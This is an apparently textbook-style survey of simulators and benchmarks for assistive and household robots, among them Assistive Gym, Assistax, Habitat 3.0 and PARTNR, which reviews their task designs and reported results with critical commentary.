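*Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simulator for tasks in which a robot gives physical care to a person with limited movement. To scratch someone's arm, for example, the robot has to control seven joints at once, find the skin, and press hard enough to help without hurting, whereas placing a block in Minecraft takes a single action. The simulator runs on PyBullet, an open-source physics engine that calculates contact forces and can simulate cloth. Researchers can choose among four commercial robots: the two-armed PR2 and Baxter, and the one-armed Jaco and Sawyer.

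| Task | What the robot has to do |
|---|---|
| Itch scratching | Move a small tool to a random spot on the right arm and scratch it |
| Bed bathing | Wipe markers, spaced 3 cm apart, off the right arm with a washcloth |
| Feeding | Bring a spoonful of small spheres to the mouth without spilling them |
| Drinking | Tip small spheres, which stand for water, from a cup into the mouth |
| Dressing | Pull the sleeve of a hospital gown up the left arm |
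| Arm manipulation | Lift an arm that hangs off the bed and lay it beside the body |

The person is a male or female model of average size with 40 movable joints. How far a real shoulder can turn depends on the position of the rest of the arm, so a neural network trained on motion-capture data judges whether each arm pose is possible. If it isn't, the simulator puts the arm back in its last possible pose. Each simulated person also has one of three impairments, chosen at random:

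- a tremor, which shifts the joints of the arm or head back and forth by up to 20 degrees;
- weakness, which reduces the strength of each joint to between 25% and 100% of normal;
- stiffness, which reduces the range of each joint to between 50% and 100% of normal.

### Scratching an itch

An episode lasts 20 simulated seconds, and the robot acts ten times per second. At each step it receives the position and orientation of its tool, its own joint angles, the force on the tool, and the positions of the person's shoulder, elbow and wrist. It then changes the angle of each joint in its arm by a small amount. If the person is active too, they sense their own joint angles and can move ten joints.

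The reward has two parts. The task part pays the robot for bringing the tool close to the itch, for pressing there with less than 10 newtons, and for making small scratching movements. The preference part subtracts points for things the person is supposed to dislike:

r_pref = −Σ αᵢ · wᵢ · Cᵢ,

where Cᵢ is the size of the problem, wᵢ is its weight, and αᵢ is 1 if the preference applies to the task and 0 if it doesn't. All six tasks draw on the same seven costs.

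| Cost | Weight |
|---|---|
| Moving the tool fast | 0.25 |
| Pressing anywhere other than the target | 0.01 |
| Pressing on the target with more than 10 newtons | 0.05 |
| Spilling food or water on the person | 1 |
| Food or water entering the mouth fast | 1 |
| Clothing pulling on the body | 0.01 |
| High pressure from a large tool | 0.01 |

The weights determine how the robot trades one cost against another. The speed cost adds the speeds of the left and right tools, and counts a one-armed robot's tool twice. If the force cost is the number of newtons, pressing on the wrong part of the arm with 10 newtons subtracts 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 points per step. Moving a one-armed robot's tool at 0.2 metres per second subtracts the same amount, 0.25 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.1.

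Assistive Gym records success separately from the reward. In a modified version of the scratching task, *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) requires meaningful contact with the itch for 25 time steps.

### A passive person and an active one

Erickson and colleagues trained every robot on every task with PPO for 10 million steps. They repeated each run three times and kept the best result. In the first set of experiments, the person tries to hold still. In the second, the person and the robot learn at the same time, with separate policies and a shared reward, a method called co-optimisation. The person has just enough strength to lift their arm and head against gravity.

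The table gives success rates over 100 trials for whichever robot earned the highest reward.

| Task | Person holds still | Person learns with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Itch scratching | 54% (Jaco) | 68% (Jaco) |
| Bed bathing | 24% (Sawyer) | 81% (Jaco) |
| Feeding | 88% (Baxter) | 99% (PR2) |
| Drinking | 72% (Sawyer) | 79% (PR2) |
| Dressing | 26% (PR2) | 89% (Sawyer) |
| Arm manipulation | 8% (PR2) | – |

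Erickson and colleagues report an average improvement of 30.4 percentage points. Bathing and dressing account for almost four fifths of it. Scratching is the only task in which both figures come from the same robot, so part of the improvement in the other tasks may be due to the change of robot. The average reward rose in 16 of the 20 combinations of robot and task, but the Baxter's reward for scratching fell from 225 to 83.

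In the arm manipulation task, the robots often lifted the person's arm with the thin edge of the tool, and they lost many points for the pressure this caused. Erickson and colleagues left this task out of the second set of experiments because an active person can often lift their arm back onto the bed without help.

That raises a doubt about the other tasks. When a person can push an arm into a sleeve, success can rise because the robot helps better or because the person does more of the work. A run in which the robot holds the gown still while the person moves would give a main-agent-alone baseline and show how much of the 89% depends on the robot.

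### What the robot already knows

Comfort counts towards the reward, but the robot doesn't have to find out what makes each person comfortable. The reward weights are not part of θ in the notation of the assistance game, because they are the same for every person in every episode. The robot therefore learns to satisfy one fixed set of preferences. For example, pressing on the itch with 9 newtons incurs no high-force penalty, whether the person has fragile skin or would like a firmer scratch.

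The robot doesn't have to find the itch. *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) describes the original formulation as one in which both the robot and the person observe the target. The results with a passive person support this, since the Jaco scratched the itch successfully in 54% of trials even though someone who holds still gives no clue to where it is.

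In feeding and drinking, the robot receives the position and orientation of the person's head, which is enough to locate the mouth. In bathing, it has to wipe the whole arm. The difficulty in all of these tasks lies in contact and control, and the robot doesn't have to work out what the person wants.

The robot isn't told which impairment the person has. The impairment affects how the person moves rather than what they want, so it resembles a partner's unknown habits in Overcooked-AI.

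### Hiding the itch from the robot

In a 2022 study, He and colleagues changed the scratching task so that only the simulated person knows where the itch is. To create people whose movements depend on the itch's location, they first trained people and robots together with the location visible to both. They then paired the trained people with a new robot that can't see the location. During training, the new robot receives rewards that depend on the location and learns to imitate the earlier robots. During testing, it has neither rewards nor robots to imitate and must rely on how the person moves.

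He and colleagues divided the surface of the arm into four equal parts. The robot trained with people whose itches were in three of the parts and was tested with people whose itches were in the fourth. The task had three versions. In the first, all the itches were along a line, and in the second they could be anywhere on the arm. The third added people who differed in how much they moved, which He and colleagues controlled by subtracting points for movement during training. People trained with a larger penalty were steadier and more likely to hold out the itchy spot for the robot.

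Their method is called PALM, short for Prediction-based Assistive Latent eMbedding. At each step:

1. A recurrent neural network reads the last four time steps and compresses them into four numbers.
2. A second network uses these numbers to predict the person's next movement.
3. The robot's policy receives the same four numbers along with its current observation, and chooses an action.

All three parts learn together. The idea is that a summary good enough to predict how someone will move should also contain what the robot needs to know about them. PALM can adapt to a new person without rewards. After 25 episodes, it compares its predictions with what the person did and adjusts its networks.

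He et al. express each score as a fraction of an oracle's reward. The oracle appears to be the robot that trained with the person and could see the itch, so a score of 1 means a robot did as well as a control that knew the goal. In the table, "new people" are those with itches in the fourth part of the arm.

| Version | PALM, familiar people | PALM, new people | PALM after adapting, new people | PALM without prediction, new people | Plain recurrent network, new people |
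|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itches along a line | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Itches anywhere | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Itches anywhere, varied activity | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

PALM did better with new people than the plain recurrent network in every version. He and colleagues credit this largely to predicting the person's movements. The fifth column offers little support for that explanation, because the same networks did about as well without the prediction task, and on the line they scored slightly higher than PALM did before adapting. The plain network's policy, unlike theirs, doesn't receive the current observation directly, which may explain much of the gap. Adapting to the new person raised PALM's score by only 0.01 to 0.03.

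Unfamiliar itch positions are only part of the problem, since PALM scored 0.34 in the hardest version even with people it had trained with. If the oracle is the robot that learned alongside each person, it has access to that person's habits as well as the location of their itch. PALM's shortfall would then reflect both uncertainty about the goal and the difficulty of coordinating with many different people. He and colleagues could separate the two by training one robot with everyone and giving it the itch's location.

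A simpler task in the same study is less open to such doubts. A two-jointed arm on a flat surface has to push a person, represented by a point, towards a hidden target. When the robot makes contact, the person pushes at right angles to the direction of the target. A robot that had learned this rule could find the target exactly by turning the direction of the push through 90 degrees. PALM trained with targets in three quarters of all directions and scored 0.72 there, but only 0.38 in the remaining quarter, or 0.43 after adapting. The rule is the same in every direction, so PALM had learned something that worked in the familiar directions without fully learning the rule.

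He and colleagues also tested bathing with a hidden goal. The robot has to clean a 10 cm long patch on the forearm, and only the person knows where it is. PALM again did better than the other methods with new people, but by a smaller margin than in scratching. He and colleagues suggest that a robot can succeed just by keeping its tool on the forearm, if the person moves and rotates the arm to bring the patch to the tool.

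### Habits that patients don't have

When a person and a robot learn together, the person learns movements that suit that robot. In one of Erickson and colleagues' examples, the person rotates their arm so that the Jaco can reach an itch on the underside. Another pair might learn to have the person lift the arm instead. Both solutions can earn a high reward, so which one a pair learns depends partly on chance. He and colleagues (2023) trained four pairs that differed only in their random seed, and the people in them ended up moving differently.

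This is the same problem as the private codes in OvercookedV2, but here it involves physical contact with a person. Patients who haven't practised with the robot may turn their arm too late, keep it still or pull it back when touched. The robot may then press on a part of the body it never encountered in training. The simulated person also has no reflexes, because it learned its movements only to increase the shared reward.

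To find such failures before a robot meets a patient, He and colleagues developed a method called RIGID. It trains a new simulated person who tries to make the robot fail while still moving much like the original one. The new person learns to maximise

−R − λ · D,

where R is the robot's reward and D measures how different the new person's movements are from the original's. A classifier that learns to tell the two apart supplies D. If λ is zero, the person is a pure saboteur. If it is very large, they are almost a copy of the original. RIGID trains 54 people with different values of λ and random seeds, then plots how natural each one looks against how badly the robot does. The outer edge of these points shows the worst failure found at each level of naturalness. A smaller area under the edge means a more robust robot.

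He and colleagues limited the itch to two places, the middle of the forearm or the middle of the upper arm, so the robot had at most one bit to infer about its location. A robot trained with PPO succeeded almost every time with its usual simulated partner. Using RIGID, they found many other simulated people who made the robot fail, even though the classifier mistook 40% to 80% of their movements for the usual partner's. In some failures, the robot hit the simulated person on the head.

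| How the robot trained | Area under the edge | Success with the usual partner |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with one person | 0.630 | 100% |
| With three people | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM | 0.668 | 95% |
| PPO, then extra training on failures found by RIGID | 0.473 | 100% |

He et al. write that the existing methods for making robots more robust improve on plain PPO, but by their own figures PALM did slightly worse than PPO. PALM's robot had trained with itches all over both arms, so training on a variety of wants may do little to prepare a robot for differences in how people move. But the gap is small, and the curves depend partly on chance. The last robot had an advantage because it trained on the kind of failure that RIGID looks for, although RIGID searches for new failures in each test.

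Behavior counts as "natural" here if it resembles the simulated partner's behavior in 40 recordings, so someone who reaches for a glass of water during the scratching might count as highly unnatural. For this reason, He and colleagues had eight novices try two of the robots in virtual reality, while one of the researchers deliberately tried to make the robots fail. RIGID found worse failures than either the novices or the researcher did, at similar levels of naturalness. But the researcher could make one of the robots fail just by stretching out an arm, which sent the robot into an unstable rotation.

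### More realistic care and more varied patients

Later simulators are meant to include more varied settings and people. *RCareWorld* (2022), which was designed in consultation with stakeholders in caregiving, includes human caregivers and care recipients, homes with different levels of accessibility, and assistive devices. It can connect to several physics engines to simulate different materials, which matters for tasks that involve both skin and cloth.

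The designers also ran a policy learned in *RCareWorld* on a real-world setup for one of its tasks. This is useful evidence that the simulated physics can be close enough to reality for a robot to use what it has learned. It provides less evidence about people's wishes, because a robot that can predict exactly how cloth stretches still has to find out whether the person wants the sleeve rolled up.

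*Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) gives up some realism for speed. Its simulator runs on graphics processors and has five tasks: scratching, feeding, bathing, repositioning a weak arm and brushing teeth. All objects are rigid and have simple shapes, and there is no dressing task. The simulated person can move only three joints of one arm, or two of the head.

Hinckeldey and colleagues report that simulation in Assistax is up to 412 times as fast as in Assistive Gym, based on running 1,024 copies of Assistax in parallel against a single copy of Assistive Gym. For a full training run of 40 million steps, they report about 20 minutes with Assistax and 8.3 hours with Assistive Gym, a factor of 25, and they call even this comparison rough.

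The extra speed makes it practical to train many patients. Assistax provides 630 simulated people for each task, who differ in their disabilities, their preferences and the habits they developed in training. Each has a preferred range of force and speed, may dislike repeated contact, and weights these preferences differently. Comfort therefore varies from person to person, unlike in Assistive Gym. Judging by the published maximum scores, preferences make up half of the total score in scratching and bathing, and 29% in the other three tasks.

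Hinckeldey and colleagues tested how well robots helped people they hadn't trained with. To make the test hard, they trained the robots with only the five people who cared most about speed, then tested them with the other 625. The robots did markedly worse with the new people, almost entirely because they failed to satisfy those people's preferences. The gap was much smaller when the researchers trained the robots with more people or chose the people at random.

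The robot is told what a person likes, such as slow, gentle contact, and doesn't have to find out. Hinckeldey and colleagues state that both the robot and the person receive the preferences as part of their observations, and they mention no exception for the tests with strangers. The hard part for the robot is acting on combinations of preferences it has never practised.

This reading also fits their finding that, when the robot and the person trained together, networks with memory did no better than networks without it, and sometimes did worse. By contrast, memory was essential in the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, where the goal was hidden. The comparison is only suggestive, since networks with memory can also be harder to train.

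Hiding the preferences from the robot would be a small change to the code, but the existing simulated people might reveal little about their preferences through their behavior. They trained with robots that already knew what they liked, so they had no reason to show it. Someone who hates fast movements may hold their arm out in the same way as someone who doesn't mind them. The simulated people would need to train again with robots that can't see their preferences, so that they could learn to pull their arm away when the robot moves too fast.

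## Tidying a home with a robot in Habitat 3.0

Habitat 3.0 is a simulator in which a robot and a person share a furnished home. Puig, Undersander and colleagues (2023) introduced it because most household simulators contained one robot and no people. Puig had earlier led the work on Watch-And-Help, whose simulator has no robots. In Habitat 3.0, the helper has a robot's body, so it can block a doorway or bump into someone.

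The 211 available homes are 3D designs rather than scans of real buildings. The experiments use 59 of them: 37 for training, 12 for validation and 10 for testing. The robot is a simulated version of Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm. A program usually controls the simulated person, called an avatar, but a human can take over with a mouse and keyboard or in virtual reality. Avatars have 12 body shapes but only one gait, because they all repeat the same short recording of a walk. In the experiments they only walk, reach, pick things up and put them down.

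One copy of the simulator runs at about 136 steps per second with a robot and an avatar, and 16 copies on one graphics processor together reach 1,191. Puig and colleagues report about 10 for the Watch-And-Help simulator, though on different hardware. They train each tidying robot for 100 million steps. Simulating that many would take about a day at 1,191 steps per second and almost four months at 10.

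### Finding and following a person

In the first task, social navigation, the robot has to find the avatar and then stay 1 to 2 metres away while facing it. The avatar walks to a series of random points. The robot receives images from a depth camera on its arm, a signal when the avatar is in view, and the distance and direction to the avatar, even when a wall is between them. It controls how fast it moves and turns. An episode lasts up to 1,500 steps and ends early if the two collide.

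Besides the share of episodes in which the robot finds the avatar, Puig and colleagues measure search efficiency and the following rate. Both compare the tested robot with an ideal one that knows the avatar's route in advance. If the ideal robot needs 100 steps to find the avatar and the tested robot needs 150, the search efficiency is 100/150 = 0.67. In a 1,500-step episode, the ideal robot would have 1,400 steps left for following, so a tested robot that keeps the right distance for 700 steps has a following rate of 0.5.

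| Robot | Found the avatar | Search efficiency | Following rate | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules and a map | 100% | 0.97 | 0.51 | 52% |
| Trained, no map | 97% | 0.65 | 0.44 | 51% |
| Trained, without the avatar's distance and direction | 76% | 0.34 | 0.29 | 48% |
| Trained, without the depth camera | 94% | 0.54 | 0.19 | 71% |

The trained robot learned to back up and make way for the avatar, as Puig and colleagues emphasise, but half of its episodes still ended in a collision. The avatar follows a fixed route and doesn't steer around the robot, which probably explains some of the collisions. Collisions also lower the following rate, because the robot gets no credit for the rest of the episode.

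A robot needs these skills to help someone around the house, but the task doesn't test whether it helps. The avatar has no job that the robot could make easier, and the robot's score doesn't depend on why the avatar is walking.

### Moving two objects

In social rearrangement, the robot and the avatar have to move two objects to their target places, which may be in different rooms. The robot receives the coordinates of both objects and both targets. It also has a depth camera, senses its own movements, and knows the distance and direction to the avatar. It chooses from ready-made skills, such as walking to the fridge or picking up an apple, and can also take small steps or turn to get out of the way. During training it earns 10 points for finishing the task and 5 for each pick-up or correct placement. It loses 0.005 points per step and 5 for a collision, which ends the episode.

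Puig and colleagues state that the robot has no access to the avatar's intentions. The robot does know where everything belongs, so the goal isn't hidden from it. As in Overcooked-AI, it only has to find out what its partner will do, in this case which object the avatar will take.

The main scores are the success rate and relative efficiency, which is the number of steps the avatar takes alone divided by the number the pair takes. A relative efficiency of 150% is therefore a speedup of 50%. (The printed formula divides by the time limit whenever the pair finishes early, which would make scores above 100% impossible. The paper's own example, in which a pair that halves the time scores 200%, shows what the authors meant.)

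For example, suppose a cup and a book are out of place, and each walk to an object or a target takes 50 steps. Working alone, the avatar would need 200 steps to move both.

| What happens | Steps | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The avatar takes the cup and the robot takes the book | 100 | 200% |
| Both go for the cup, the avatar gets it, and the robot goes back for the book | 150 | 133% |
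| Both go for the cup, and the avatar ends up moving both objects | 200 | 100% |
| The same, but the robot also blocks a doorway for 20 steps | 220 | 91% |

The robot knows both targets in every row, so the differences come entirely from how the robot and the avatar divide the work and whether they get in each other's way. Watching the avatar before choosing an object still helps, though a wrong choice only wastes time. If the avatar is equally likely to start with either object, a robot that picks one immediately takes 125 steps on average, while one that watches for 10 steps and then chooses correctly takes 110.

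### Robots that always take the same object

Puig and colleagues trained robots with different sets of partners. Some partners were policies that learned alongside the robot, and others were planners with a fixed job. They tested each robot with the partners it had trained with, and then with a group of six learned partners and four planners. One planner moves both objects, two move one object each, and one stands still. Each robot had already trained with about a third of this group.

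| Partners in training | Success, familiar partners | Efficiency, familiar | Success, group of ten | Efficiency, group of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One learned partner | 98.5% | 159% | 50.9% | 106% |
| Eight learned partners | 92.2% | 135% | 48.5% | 100% |
| One planner that always moves the same object | 91.2% | 152% | 50.4% | 110% |
| Two planners, each with its own object | 66.9% | 110% | 70.2% | 102% |
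| Those two and one that moves both | 77.8% | 119% | 71.8% | 102% |
| Those three and one that stands still | 72.4% | 105% | 71.3% | 104% |

The third and fourth rows show most clearly how much uncertainty about the partner reduces performance. Adding a second planner that takes the other object lowered success with familiar partners from 91.2% to 66.9% and eliminated most of the time saved. A robot that quickly recognised which object its partner was going for should have done almost as well with two planners as with one.

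The robots trained with a single partner learned to take one object and leave the other. They were fast and reliable when their partner took the other object, but usually failed when it took the same one, because nobody moved the second object. The robot trained with one planner almost always succeeded with some partners and almost never with others.

That robot also had the highest average efficiency with the group of ten, although it failed half of the time. As in the example with two tables, averaging a ratio favours a robot that is sometimes very fast but often fails. The robots trained with two or more planners finished about 20 percentage points more tasks, but their average efficiency was slightly lower. Some of the averages are also low because a robot can't divide the work with a partner that stands still.

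Robots can also score higher on efficiency by yielding less to their partners. Puig and colleagues retrained the robot from the fifth row without the small movements it used to make way. Its efficiency with the group of ten rose from 102% to 112%, and its success rate from 71.8% to 76.8%, but its collision rate almost doubled, from 17% to 33%.

All of these robots had perfect skills, with a map of the home and a grip that never failed. When the same robot used learned skills instead, its success with familiar partners fell from 77.8% to about 41%, and it moved only 12% of the objects. Relative efficiency fell to 80%, which means the avatar would have been faster alone. The robot had not practised with these less reliable skills, so more training might recover some of the loss.

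### Making the training partners different

Training with eight learned partners didn't help the robot work with new ones, because the eight were too similar. *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (Szot, Jain and colleagues, 2023) had reported the same problem in the original version of the task. That version has two wheeled Fetch robots instead of a robot and an avatar, and its three jobs are setting a table, tidying a house and putting away groceries. The robots know where each object starts and where it belongs. Partners that differed only in their random starting weights tended to learn the same habit, such as always reaching for the bowl.

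Their method, Behavior Diversity Play, rewards partners for being different:

1. One network controls all the training partners. At the start of each episode it receives a number z from 1 to 8, which tells it which partner to play.
2. A second network, the discriminator, sees what the partner did and guesses z.
3. The first network earns a reward for doing the task and a bonus for behaviour that makes z easy to guess.
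4. A new robot then trains with all eight partners.

The first network maximises

J + α · ( E[log q(z | τ)] + H(a | o, z) ),

where J is the expected task reward, τ is the sequence of states, q is the probability that the discriminator gives to the true z, and α sets the size of the bonus. H is the entropy of the partner's actions a given its observations o, which encourages it to try more of what is possible. If all eight partners behave alike, the discriminator can only guess, and the log term is log(1/8) = −2.08. If each has its own recognisable habits, the term approaches 0.

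Szot and colleagues tested the robots with three scripted and eight learned partners that none of the robots had encountered before. The table gives each success rate, followed by the time the pair saved compared with one robot working alone. A minus sign means the pair was slower.

| Training method | Set the table | Tidy the house | Put away groceries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, trained in random pairs | 30% (−13%) | 57% (+24%) | 56% (+21%) |
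| Fictitious co-play | 38% (−7%) | 34% (−11%) | 30% (−6%) |
| Behavior Diversity Play | 46% (+19%) | 67% (+32%) | 76% (+44%) |

Without the discriminator, success at setting the table stayed high with familiar partners, at 77%, but fell to 23% with new ones. Puig and colleagues didn't include this method in their comparison, so it is unclear whether it would beat planned partners in Habitat 3.0.

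Szot and colleagues describe the partners as having preferences about who does which job, which the robot can't observe. A partner that always takes the bowl and one that always takes the fruit are working toward the same final arrangement of the table.

### Hiding where things belong

A small change to the inputs would turn social rearrangement into a test of goal inference. The avatar would still receive the target coordinates, but the robot would not, and the targets would vary between episodes. The existing robot, which is given the targets, could serve as a control.

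In the example with the cup and the book, suppose that both belong in the same room and that the robot learns which room only when the avatar puts the cup down at step 100. The robot can fetch the book in the meantime, wait, and deliver it by step 150. Relative efficiency would be 133% instead of 200% because the robot didn't know the goal from the start.

Two objects would probably be too few, since the avatar would have finished half the job by the time it gave its first clue. The places would also need some pattern, so that the robot could use where the avatar puts one object to predict where another belongs. For example, someone who puts one book in the study probably wants the others there too. Finally, a misplaced object should have a consequence for the avatar, such as time spent looking for it.

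Several studies hide the person's preferred places for objects from the robot. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025), a robot adds objects to a partly furnished arrangement and infers where they belong from what is already there and earlier arrangements. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) also lets the robot decide not to place an object, which matters when a wrong guess makes work for someone. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) tests whether an agent remembers a user's preferences from past episodes. It compares tasks that have the same goal but different instructions, so a drop in performance suggests a problem with memory rather than with moving objects. The first two papers focus on where the robot should put things. Adding an avatar that tidies at the same time would also test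 whether the robot can learn the arrangement quickly enough to save that person work.

### A hidden destination and a hidden object

Two later studies in Habitat 3.0 hide a different part of the request. *Situated Instruction Following* (Min, Puig and colleagues, 2024) hides where the person is going. The robot first explores the home. The person then asks for a cup, mentions that they will be washing their face, and walks off. If the home has several bathrooms, the robot can follow the person until their destination is clear, then fetch the cup. If there is only one, following them wastes time, and the robot fails if it follows them for more than 50 steps.

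Min and colleagues tested a system called Reasoner, which uses GPT-4o to plan. With perfect object recognition, it succeeded in 75% of the ambiguous tasks but only 15% of the clear ones, because it kept deciding that it needed more evidence. The scoring rule exaggerates this failure. Reasoner asks GPT-4o every 20 steps whether it has seen enough, so three "no" answers in a row lead to 60 steps of following, and the task counts as failed even if the cup reaches its destination. Still, the result shows that the robot was bad at judging when to stop watching, which the original Watch-And-Help did not test.

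In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the robot isn't told exactly which object the person wants. The person asks it to put "the cup" on the coffee table, but there are several cups. The robot can ask yes-or-no questions about an object's appearance, size or location. The answers come from a language model that has been told which cup is the right one.

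| Helper | Success in new homes | Success with new kinds of ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with camera images | 25.2% | 19.8% |
| Small model trained on example solutions | 48.2% | 34.1% |
| Small model trained with rewards for useful questions | 89.8% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o with a complete written description of the home and examples | 96.2% | 94.7% |

Robots trained to do the task without asking questions performed close to chance, so success depends on finding out what the person wants. The gap between the two GPT-4o rows shows how much of the difficulty comes from exploring and recognising objects. In new homes, the best small model asked 2.6 times as many questions as necessary, which a real person might find tiresome.

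In both studies, the person leaves the whole errand to the robot. Neither measures how much time the robot saves someone who is also working, as relative efficiency was designed to do. *PARTNR* (2024) uses the same simulator but again has a partner who works alongside the robot, on tasks described in words.

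## Household tasks given in words in PARTNR

Chang, Chhablani and colleagues built the PARTNR benchmark on Habitat 3.0 but replaced the target coordinates of social rearrangement with written instructions, such as moving all the dirty plates to the sink. A robot and a simulated person carry out each instruction together. The benchmark has 100,000 training tasks in 37 houses, plus 1,000 validation tasks and 1,000 test tasks in 23 other houses.

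The robot can walk around, open and close furniture, and carry one object at a time. The simulated person can do all of this and also clean, fill, pour, and switch things on and off. There are four kinds of task, and one task can combine several of the last three.

| Kind | Example | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Free order | Move all the dirty plates to the sink | Nothing beyond finding and moving the plates |
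| Spatial | Put the books on the shelf next to each other | Where the objects are relative to each other |
| Ordered | Clear the candles off the table before bringing the plates | Which step comes first |
| Different abilities | Wash the dishes, then put them on the shelves | Only the person can wash |

### How language models wrote the tasks

Writing 100,000 tasks by hand would have taken too long, so Chang and colleagues used language models for most of the work:

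1. Llama 3 70B received a list of a house's rooms, furniture and available objects. It wrote tasks and chose where the objects should start.
2. The simulator rejected impossible tasks, such as clearing dishes from the living room of a house without one. People then edited the rest to make them more varied, which left 1,000 verified tasks.
3. Llama adapted these tasks to other houses, for example by turning dishes in the living room into toys in the bedroom.
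4. CodeLlama 70B wrote a program for each task to check whether the agents had completed it. As an example, it received the program that people had corrected for the original task.

The corrected examples raised the share of accurate checking programs from 50% to 92%. About 90% of the adapted instructions were sound, so roughly 83% of tasks had no error in either the instruction or the program. The most common fault in the instructions was mentioning an object or piece of furniture that didn't exist in the house. People checked every validation and test task but only 2,000 of the training tasks, so about one in six of the rest may contain a mistake.

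### From a sentence to a score

In one task, the agents have to tidy the family room by putting the toys in the toy box and then setting the plants on the shelf next to each other. The room has two toys, two plants and two shelves. The checking program turns the sentence into five statements:

| | What must become true | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The toy fire truck is in the toy box | Before 3, 4 and 5 |
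| 2 | The toy food is in the toy box | Before 3, 4 and 5 |
| 3 | The first plant is on either shelf | After 1 and 2 |
| 4 | The second plant is on either shelf | After 1 and 2 |
| 5 | The plants are within half a metre of each other | While 3 and 4 are true |

The agents succeed only if all five statements are still true at the end. Suppose they put the toys away and then place both plants on one shelf, a metre apart. They have satisfied four of the five statements, so the task is 80% complete but counts as a failure. They also fail if they put out the plants before putting the toys away, even though the order doesn't change how the room looks at the end.

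The program can also require the agents to keep to the same choice across steps. If they have to bring two cups to the kitchen, fill them and take them to the dining table, they can choose any two cups but must use the same two throughout. It doesn't matter which agent does each step.

### One planner or two

In most of the experiments, Llama 3.1 70B controls both agents. It reads a text description of the house and the actions so far, writes a short piece of reasoning and chooses the next action, which a program carries out perfectly. Either one copy of the model chooses actions for both agents (central control) or each agent has its own copy (separate control). Chang and colleagues also ran the tasks with a single agent, which serves as a main-agent-alone baseline. The speedups below are calculated from their average step counts on the validation tasks.

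| Object locations | Control | Success | Steps | Speedup over one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | One agent | 73% | 1,590 | – |
| Known | Two agents, central | 74% | 1,347 | 18% |
| Known | Two agents, separate | 74% | 1,916 | −17% |
| Unknown | One agent | 73% | 2,519 | – |
| Unknown | Two agents, central | 74% | 2,298 | 10% |
| Unknown | Two agents, separate | 73% | 3,295 | −24% |

The success rate is almost the same in every row, so the step counts are a much better measure of how well the agents work together. Having to search for objects adds about 70% to a pair's steps, and controlling the two agents separately adds a little over 40%, whether or not they know where things are. Two agents with separate planners take more steps than one agent alone.

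With locations unknown, separately controlled agents pick up their first object sooner than a single agent does, after 995 steps on average compared with 1,122. But 21% of the pair's successful actions bring the task no closer to completion, compared with about 5% for one agent and 4% under central control. Chang and colleagues found that the agents often repeated work because they were unsure whether their partner had done it, and sometimes undid finished work. Part of the pair's delay may also come from the rule that an episode continues until both agents declare the task finished, because an agent that keeps checking can add steps after the work is complete.

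The robot did 60% of the subtasks under separate control and 49% under central control, but the pair was slower under separate control. The robot's share of the work can therefore be a misleading measure of how much it helps, as it can in Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game.

On the test tasks, even central control brought little benefit. When locations were unknown, it saved less than 2% of the steps a single agent took, and the success rate fell from 68% with one agent to 56%. Separately controlled agents succeeded in 63% of tasks.

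### Order and abilities

Separately controlled agents completed 82% of the free-order tasks but only 60% of the ordered ones and 66% of those that need the person's extra abilities. Chang and colleagues take this as evidence that language models are bad at reasoning about order and about what each agent can do. The claim about order is plausible, but the one about abilities is doubtful, because the single agent's success rate also fell, from 85% on free-order tasks to 68% on tasks that need the extra abilities. An agent working alone doesn't have to decide who does the washing, so something else must make these tasks hard, perhaps the number of steps or the need to keep track of what is already clean.

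### Scripts, skills and smaller models

Chang and colleagues also wrote a scripted planner, which receives the checking program and controls both agents. With all locations known, it completed 84% of the validation tasks in 1,261 steps, compared with 74% in 1,347 steps for Llama under central control. This comparison roughly shows the effect of knowing the goal, though the two planners also differ in other ways. The scripted planner failed 16% of the tasks, and misunderstanding the instruction can't have been the cause. It completed only 69% of the test tasks, compared with 73% for a single Llama agent that knew all the locations.

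The next table shows the effects of changing things other than the planning arrangement. Every row uses separate control and unknown locations, and Llama 3.1 70B simulates the person.

| Robot | Validation: success | Validation: steps | Test: success | Test: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73% | 3,295 | 63% | 3,353 |
| The same, shown a successful example of a similar task | 71% | 3,467 | 62% | 3,489 |
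| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 3,699 | 51% | 4,100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 70% | 3,229 | 51% | 3,461 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with learned skills | 57% | 6,495 | 50% | 5,906 |
| The same, recognising objects from camera images | 30% | 12,491 | – | – |

Learned skills sometimes fail to pick up an object or search only part of a room, and the language model often doesn't recover. Recognising objects from images adds errors, such as mistaking a shelf for a table. The 30% therefore reflects the performance of the whole robot and is a poor measure of how well Llama plans.

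The fine-tuned model learned from 1,226 successful episodes by the larger model and chooses actions 8.6 times as fast. Chang and colleagues describe its performance as on par with the larger model's. That fits the validation results but not the test results, where fine-tuning saved steps without raising the success rate. The speed could still matter to a real person waiting for the robot.

### Results with newer models

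*Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (Li, Hamilton and colleagues, 2025) tested several newer models. With separate control and unknown locations, o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers, had a success rate of 77%. GPT-4o scored 73%, the same as Llama 3.1 70B, and a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek R1 scored 65%. All three averaged between 4,293 and 5,375 steps, more than Llama 3.1 70B.

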